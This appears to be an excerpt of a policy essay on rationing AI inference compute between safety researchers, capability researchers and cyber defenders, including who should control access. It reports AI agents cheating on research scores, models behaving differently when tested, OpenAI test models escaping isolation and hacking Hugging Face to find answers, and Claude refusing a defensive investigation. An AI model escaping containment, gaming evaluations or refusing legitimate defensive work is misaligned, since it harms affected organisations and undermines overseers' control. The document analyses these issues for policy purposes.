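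Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. The comparison with Chen and colleagues is still useful because both studies used Opus 4.8. The model made steady progress when it had a reliable score to improve, but stalled when it had to decide what would count as an answer.

Spending far more on each paper doesn't reliably help either. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared ordinary coding agents, which cost about $9 per paper, with a specialised system that cost about $1,040. Papers from the best ordinary agent, Claude Code, had an average review score of 5.45, compared with 5.06 for the specialised system. The systems differed in more than their budgets, so this doesn't show that extra compute made the papers worse.

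### Other limits on safety researchers

No published survey seems to have asked outside safety researchers whether inference budgets hold them back. Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, say they have far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them, and they expect the bottleneck to move from people to designing good tests. Inference budgets may matter more to researchers outside large AI companies, although well-known organisations can get them without a rationing scheme. METR, for example, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it model access and tokens for its evaluations and research. A doctoral student without those contacts has to pay for model use.

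This research also needs chips for training, not just tokens. Every method in the study by Chen and colleagues involved training a model, and 150 half-hour attempts take 75 hours on an H200. If their agents had twice the inference budget but the same number of chips for training, they could write more proposals than they could test.

Some safety research requires access that a larger token budget doesn't provide. Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal activity or to change the weights. Outsiders can use open-weight models, as Chen and colleagues did for most of their work, but only Anthropic could provide an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. Wen and colleagues needed access to Anthropic's production system to learn that their method did not carry over to it. For an outside alignment researcher, such access may be more useful than 20 times as many tokens.

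Human supervision is scarce even inside the AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions are waiting for a person around 80% of the time. Anthropic's monitoring models also flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and people review about 50 of them.

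Larger budgets add to the work of checking for cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same model to get a lucky score. At the same rate, 100 times as many attempts would include 3,900 cases. Chen and colleagues had Claude confirm the suspected cases, which saves people's time but could miss mistakes that the monitor and the researcher share.

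### Where a very large budget would help

Safety researchers have a better claim to large inference budgets when they look for rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, a tester needs about 3/*p* independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. The table shows what those runs would cost if each is a short question, at an assumed one cent, or a 50-million-token agent run, at the $42 estimated earlier.

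| Failure rate | Runs needed | Cost with short questions | Cost with long agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3 | $12,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $126,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $1.26 million |

Almost any researcher can afford the short questions, but few outside a large company could pay for 30,000 long runs, which a token cap on ordinary accounts would also rule out. Long runs matter because harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, as Chen and colleagues point out. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. If each test takes days of agent work, alignment research will slow down unless someone provides much more compute, and even that would not make each run much shorter.

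The calculation also assumes that the test can reveal the failure. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one deliberately trained to be misaligned. Running such a test 30,000 times would give false reassurance, so researchers would first have to design a better one.

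### Studying expensive systems before they spread

Ord suggests that safety researchers may also have a chance to study a new system while it is still too expensive for wide use. If developers reach a new level of capability by using 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the system. Each copy may cost more than a person doing the same work, so few businesses would use it. Developers could also use this period to show policymakers what the system can do.

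Suppose the first system that can replace a software engineer costs $1,000 an hour, and the engineer costs $100. A safety laboratory could pay $200,000 to study the system for 200 hours. If the cost of the same work falls 5- to 13-fold a year, the system will cost no more than the engineer after 11 to 17 months. Free credits from the provider would let the laboratory make full use of those months to study the system.

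This argument is strongest for research that studies the expensive system itself. It is weaker for research that uses the system to do work, because a developer can use the same system to build its next model. A bank has no reason to pay $1,000 an hour for work that a person will do for $100, but an AI company might pay that much if the work brings its next model forward by a month and competitors are close behind.

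A developer could also keep the expensive system to itself and distil it into a cheaper product. Ord warns that policymakers would then know less about the most advanced systems. Outside safety researchers would lose much of the time that high prices were supposed to give them.

### Why the same budget speeds up capability research

The agents that Chen and colleagues built need little change to do capability research. Given a programming benchmark instead of the deception benchmark, the agents will search for training methods that improve programming. Kirgis and colleagues list other experiments in which agents beat human experts at making small language models train more efficiently.

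Bowkis and colleagues argue that capability research generally has tighter feedback, because a developer can train a model, measure its performance and try again. A simple calculation shows how this could widen the gap. Suppose agents make crisp work ten times as fast and leave other work unchanged. If *x* is the share of research time that goes to crisp work, the overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − *x*) + *x*/10)

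If, for example, the shares were 80% for capability research and 40% for safety research, capability research would go 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.6 times as fast. Giving both groups the same extra compute would therefore speed up safety research but leave it further behind. If only safety researchers got the extra compute, they would gain on capability researchers. A safety advantage therefore depends on how much compute each group receives.

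Developers are already using agents this way. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which can do well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The same weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist warned about the dangers of faster AI progress and called on companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

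Safety research and capabilities research can't always be clearly separated. A safety team that learns how to stop a model from cheating on programming tests also makes the model better at programming. The developer may need that improvement for safety, but it doesn't give safety research a lead over capabilities research.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team, called Superalignment. Both resigned the following May, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

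OpenAI never gave the team its 20%, according to half a dozen people whom Fortune (2024) described as familiar with the work. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never used close to the promised amount. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the share at 1–2%. That figure is second-hand, and neither account comes from published records.

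The promise was also vague. One person quoted by Quartz said OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20% or 5% a year for four years. OpenAI has since described the promise as a commitment to safety research in general, not to that team.

The value of a 20% pledge also depends on what the 20% is measured against. Suppose the company spread 20% of its 2023 compute evenly over four years, while its total compute doubled every year. Safety's share of total compute would be 5% in the first year, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and about 0.6% in the fourth. The company could keep its promise while almost all its new compute went to other work.

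The team's experience suggests that a shortage of compute can hold back safety researchers, even if Wen and colleagues are right that Anthropic is shorter of people than of compute. It also suggests that promising researchers a share of compute offers little protection when product teams want the same chips. When Leike left OpenAI, he said that safety had "taken a backseat" there, and Fortune later listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner among other safety researchers who had left. Both men later worked with Wen on the Anthropic study.

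### What developers disclose now

Outsiders still can't tell how the leading companies divide their compute between safety and capability research. OpenAI reported in November that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Neither figure separates the two kinds of research. METR had planned to verify how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety as part of a wider assessment, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped partway through.

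Even if a company honestly reported the safety share of its compute, the figure would depend on what it counted as safety. OpenAI's new monitoring system runs detectors on every token and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use much more compute. This monitoring makes OpenAI's experiments safer, but most of it is not alignment research. If OpenAI counted it as safety compute, the safety share could rise only because the company was running more capability experiments.

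The division will be harder to track as agents take over more research decisions. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how much compute agents can assign to experiments without human approval. They worry that a misaligned agent could approve safety experiments that waste resources, or spend compute on improving its own hacking skills. A company could then give its safety team a large budget on paper even though no person decided how to spend it.

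## What are the costs of rationing, and who should decide?

Rationing would keep large inference budgets from some people who would use them well, and it would give a lot of power to whoever keeps the list of approved users. It would also cost providers money and send some of their customers to competitors. Developers and the US government both restricted access to AI models in 2026, and the results suggest that neither should decide alone who gets access.

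### Approving attackers and rejecting defenders

Whoever decides can approve an attacker or turn away a defender. Let *q* be the chance that an applicant is an attacker, *b* the benefit if the applicant is honest, and *h* the extra harm an attacker could do with the larger budget. Approval does more good than harm, on average, if:

*q* < *b* / (*b* + *h*)

If *h* is 100 times *b*, the decider should approve only applicants with less than about a 1% chance of being attackers. But *h* includes only the harm that an attacker couldn't do without approval. If attackers could do 80% of the damage anyway, through false accounts or an open-weight model, *h* falls to 20 times *b* and the threshold rises to almost 5%. These numbers are invented, but in general a decider should approve people more readily when the cap is easy to evade, because honest defenders will obey it and attackers won't.

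Giving access only to a list of large, well-known organisations lets in very few attackers, and the list takes little time to draw up. Including companies whose software is widely used also makes sense, since one repair protects all their customers. But Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that Anthropic's first partners were mostly big US firms, while much of the infrastructure that other organisations depend on is outside the United States.

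The same amount of extra compute can also help a small defender more than a large one. For AISI's hypothetical model, each doubling of the token budget adds 5.4 percentage points. If that trend holds up to 100 million tokens per task, raising a hospital's budget from 2 million to 4 million would help as much as raising a large firm's from 50 million to 100 million, while using one twenty-fifth as many extra tokens. The large firm might also have bought the extra tokens itself.

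| Defenders | Why a rule based on size and reputation excludes them | What a wider rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and small utilities | They have few security staff | Access through a security company that serves many of them |
| Open-source maintainers | Many are volunteers with no company behind them | Proof of their role from the project's public history |
| Independent researchers | They have no employer to vouch for them | Published work, references or a sponsoring institution |
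| Defenders abroad | Providers find them harder to check, and export rules may bar them | Checks by a trusted agency in their own country |

IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends judging defenders by how much depends on them and how securely they can use the tools. A rural hospital would score well on the first criterion and badly on the second, so a decider who added the two scores would rank it below a large bank.

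Ee and Kraprayoon suggest two ways to choose which defenders get access first. One is to favour cloud companies and firms that run security for many clients, because they could protect hundreds of hospitals without anyone vetting each one. The other is to favour energy, water, transport and communications, where a successful attack would do the most damage.

### Defenders need help as well as permission

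A water utility with an approved budget of 50 million tokens gains nothing if nobody there can run the agent or act on its findings. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to also pay to turn general models into tools for particular kinds of organisation, and to send engineers to work alongside the staff who will use them. National laboratories could, for example, provide simulated copies of industrial control systems so that developers can test a tool without endangering a working plant. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

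The US government has cut back the agency best placed to organise this. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps banks, power plants and other organisations protect their networks. It had lost more than a third of its workforce by April 2026, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it had no access to Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, did have access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, and it is unclear why the agency lacked access. A month later, CISA was planning to hire more than 300 people, but former officials worried that it was poorly prepared for AI-assisted attacks, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

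Even a well-known technology company can lack permission to use a model for defensive work when it needs to. Claude refused much of Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in because, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack.

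A compute cap could cause a similar delay. If each event took 1,000 tokens, reading that log once would take 17 million tokens, more than a 10-million-token cap would allow. A company that rarely investigates attacks would also have no history of heavy use to justify a higher limit. A rationing scheme would therefore need an emergency allowance that victims can get almost immediately. To stop attackers from inventing emergencies, the provider could restrict the allowance to organisations whose identity it had already checked.

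Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### Concentrated power

Defenders get a head start only if other people can't use the same capability. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restricted access divides society into haves and have-nots. It also prevents other people from inspecting the capability, which makes it harder to check a developer's claims, such as Anthropic's claims about how great an advance Mythos was.

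Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) takes this worry furthest. Even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. AI systems that surpass the best human experts could replace many of these people and obey only a few leaders. Forethought treats exclusive access as a danger in its own right. Executives or officials could claim that security requires them to keep the newest AI to themselves, then use millions of copies to design weapons, plan strategy and break into military systems. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

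This scenario requires AI far more capable than the models of 2025, and it is most likely if one project gets well ahead of the rest. Giving 200 organisations credits to repair their software is far from this scenario, but capping the public's compute while leaving insiders' compute unlimited would be a move towards it, and supporters would justify both on grounds of security. Forethought recommends that developers share their capabilities with several independent groups and disclose how they use their compute. A long list of approved users with different interests fits that advice much better than a short list chosen by one office.

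Selling compute to anyone who can pay concentrates capability too. At the earlier estimate of about $42 for a 50-million-token run, a company with $10 million can buy about 238,000 runs and a volunteer with $100 can buy two. Abolishing customer caps also wouldn't limit how much compute developers and governments use for themselves, which is Ord's larger worry.

An open market, however, spreads purchasing power among many companies, and no single official can cut them all off. Rationing gives someone the power to cut off access, and the June suspension of Fable and Mythos shows how far that power can reach. The US Commerce Department had required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls an unprecedented use of export controls. The order covered every foreign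 national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions after about three weeks, according to DW, but until then most defenders who relied on the models had to do without them.

### Approved users can still cause harm

Checking who a user is does not ensure that the user's agents will act as intended. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual refusals reduced. The models were supposed to be isolated, but OpenAI (2026) says they used a substantial amount of inference compute to find a way onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. They also used accounts on four other services, and OpenAI found a few more cases of account access in other evaluations.

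No rationing scheme would have refused OpenAI a large budget on its own model. The tests also had a protective purpose, since developers need to know what a model can do before they release it. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). With a smaller budget, the agents might have run out of tokens before they succeeded, but this is only a guess because OpenAI's statement gives no token count.

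The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that employees began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 July. Approved users therefore need budget limits and live monitoring as well as a background check. A safety researcher who asks to run 1,000 agents for a week should have to show how the agents will be isolated and who can stop them. OpenAI has since tightened its controls, which has slowed its research somewhat.

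Unapproved users can also gain access to a restricted model. In April, Anthropic investigated a report that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos, according to AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

Government agencies raise a separate problem because some attack networks as well as defend them. If an intelligence agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maintainer or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. A larger inference budget would help it find more flaws without affecting that choice. Axios' earlier *Scoop* (2026) could not establish how the NSA was using Mythos, although other organisations were mostly scanning their own systems. The report contains no evidence that the NSA kept flaws secret. A scheme meant to help defenders could still require every government user to report flaws to maintainers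 by a fixed deadline, and give no defensive allowance to agencies that refuse.

### Reserved chips and lost customers

A provider that reserves chips for defenders gives up sales whenever those chips sit idle. Suppose a provider's chips could earn $100 million a month at list price, and it reserves 10% of them for defenders, who pay half price and use 60% of the reserve. The provider earns $3 million a month from chips that could have earned $10 million. Of the $7 million it loses, $3 million comes from the discount and $4 million from idle time.

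If the provider can sell the idle time to other customers and interrupt their work whenever a defender needs the chips, the loss falls to $3 million. Giving defenders priority is therefore cheaper than holding a fixed reserve. The provider can also combine priority with a cap, because it can use spare chips to serve more customers without letting any one of them exceed the limit.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a reserve would cost a particular company. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported that when the White House opposed wider access to Mythos in the spring, David Sacks, who advised it on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". Neither side's published statements included figures that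 would settle the matter.

A provider that capped usage alone would also lose business to its competitors. Suppose two providers each earn $100 million from heavy users. If both impose the same cap, each loses $10 million because customers use less. If only one does, it loses $40 million, of which $30 million goes to its competitor. Even if both would accept a $10 million loss for the sake of security, neither wants to go first and risk losing $40 million.

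Hugging Face's move to GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how quickly a user can switch models. Sacks cited it as proof that limits on American models only make them less competitive. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His company depends on open models, and both men were talking about refusals rather than compute caps. But a customer who reaches a compute cap has much the same reason to leave.

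A government can prevent one provider from undercutting another's limits by restricting both. In June, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But it had no such control over Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 the same month.

### Developer, government or independent body

| | Developer | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Knows its models and its customers' token use, but not what customers do elsewhere | Has intelligence about attackers, but few people who can test models | Depends on what companies and governments share |
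| Accountability | Mainly to owners and customers | To courts and voters, if the rules are public | To its founding rules and whoever enforces them |
| Speed | Can change an account's limit within hours | Can impose a ban overnight, but may take weeks to arrange exceptions | Probably slow, unless it has staff for emergencies |
| Conflict of interest | Sells tokens and may compete with applicants | Attacks networks as well as defending them, and may favour political allies | Small, if neither companies nor officials control its funding |

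A developer is the obvious choice to make day-to-day decisions because it already checks identities and counts tokens, but its own interests could bias its decisions. It could favour a customer that spends heavily, or deny a large budget to a safety researcher who is looking for embarrassing failures in its model. It could also refuse a long run to a capability researcher at a competing company who has a good reason for one. These abuses are hypothetical, but a rejected applicant would have trouble detecting them.

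A government can apply the same rules to every provider it regulates, but unpublished rules can confuse companies, as they did in the US. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the administration was choosing which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House described participation as voluntary. By September, companies were eager to join the government's "trusted partner" programme but confused about it, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

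The administration still had not released its framework in mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that, as a result, it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. A hospital that did not get access could not know whether it had missed a requirement or whether nobody had considered the hospital at all.

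Relations between officials and a company can also affect access. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the NSA, part of the same department, was using Mythos. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, told Axios that regulating through contracts gives enormous power to the agency that negotiates them. She was discussing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but an unpublished list of partners gives officials similar freedom.

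The US government also has few people to do this work. Its centre for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference, while others thought the move might bring the centre more money and influence.

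An independent body would have fewer reasons to favour particular applicants, but someone would have to create it and give it access to company records. The closest existing arrangement is a voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The companies will choose and pay the auditors, who will monitor model safety. None of the announced milestones concerns who gets inference compute.

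Dividing the work would avoid some of these weaknesses. An independent body could set the criteria and hear appeals, providers could check applicants and enforce the limits, and governments could supply intelligence about attackers and hold all providers to the same minimum rules. None of the proposals discussed here sets out this exact arrangement. Setting it up would take longer than creating a list kept by one company, so a provider facing an urgent threat would probably have to start alone and hand over some of its decisions later.

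### Rules for whoever decides

Any of the three would need rules on four matters.

- Published criteria. Applicants should know what evidence they need, how large a budget each kind of work can justify, and which uses are off limits. A developer should state whether competitors may apply. A government should publish how it separates defensive from offensive work, even if it keeps intelligence about individual applicants secret. An independent body should disclose its members' financial interests.

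- Appeal. A rejected applicant should get a reason and a second decision from someone else. At a developer, that person should not work in sales. Applicants to a government scheme should be able to go to court. An independent body needs a separate panel for appeals. Emergency requests need an answer in hours, because the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was over in four days.

- Expiry dates. Approvals should end after a fixed period, since staff leave and organisations change what they do. Caps should end too, unless the decider can show that they still delay attackers. Given how quickly open-weight models catch up, a review every six months would be reasonable. Governments need this rule most, because officials may find a temporary power useful for other purposes.

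- Reporting of budgets granted. A statement that 500 hospitals have access does not reveal whether each can use a million tokens or a billion. The decider should publish the tokens granted and used by type of organisation and by country, along with the number of rejections. An auditor could see the names, which might help attackers choose targets if they were public. An independent body would need the legal power to demand these figures from providers.

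The reports should also cover the largest runs that developers and governments make for themselves. Ord told 80,000 Hours that existing rules often apply only to released models, so they can fail to cover a company's internal use. One internal job with a million times the usual inference would use as much compute as a million ordinary users, but that could still be small compared with the compute used to train the model. An outsider who saw only the company's total compute use might not notice the job.
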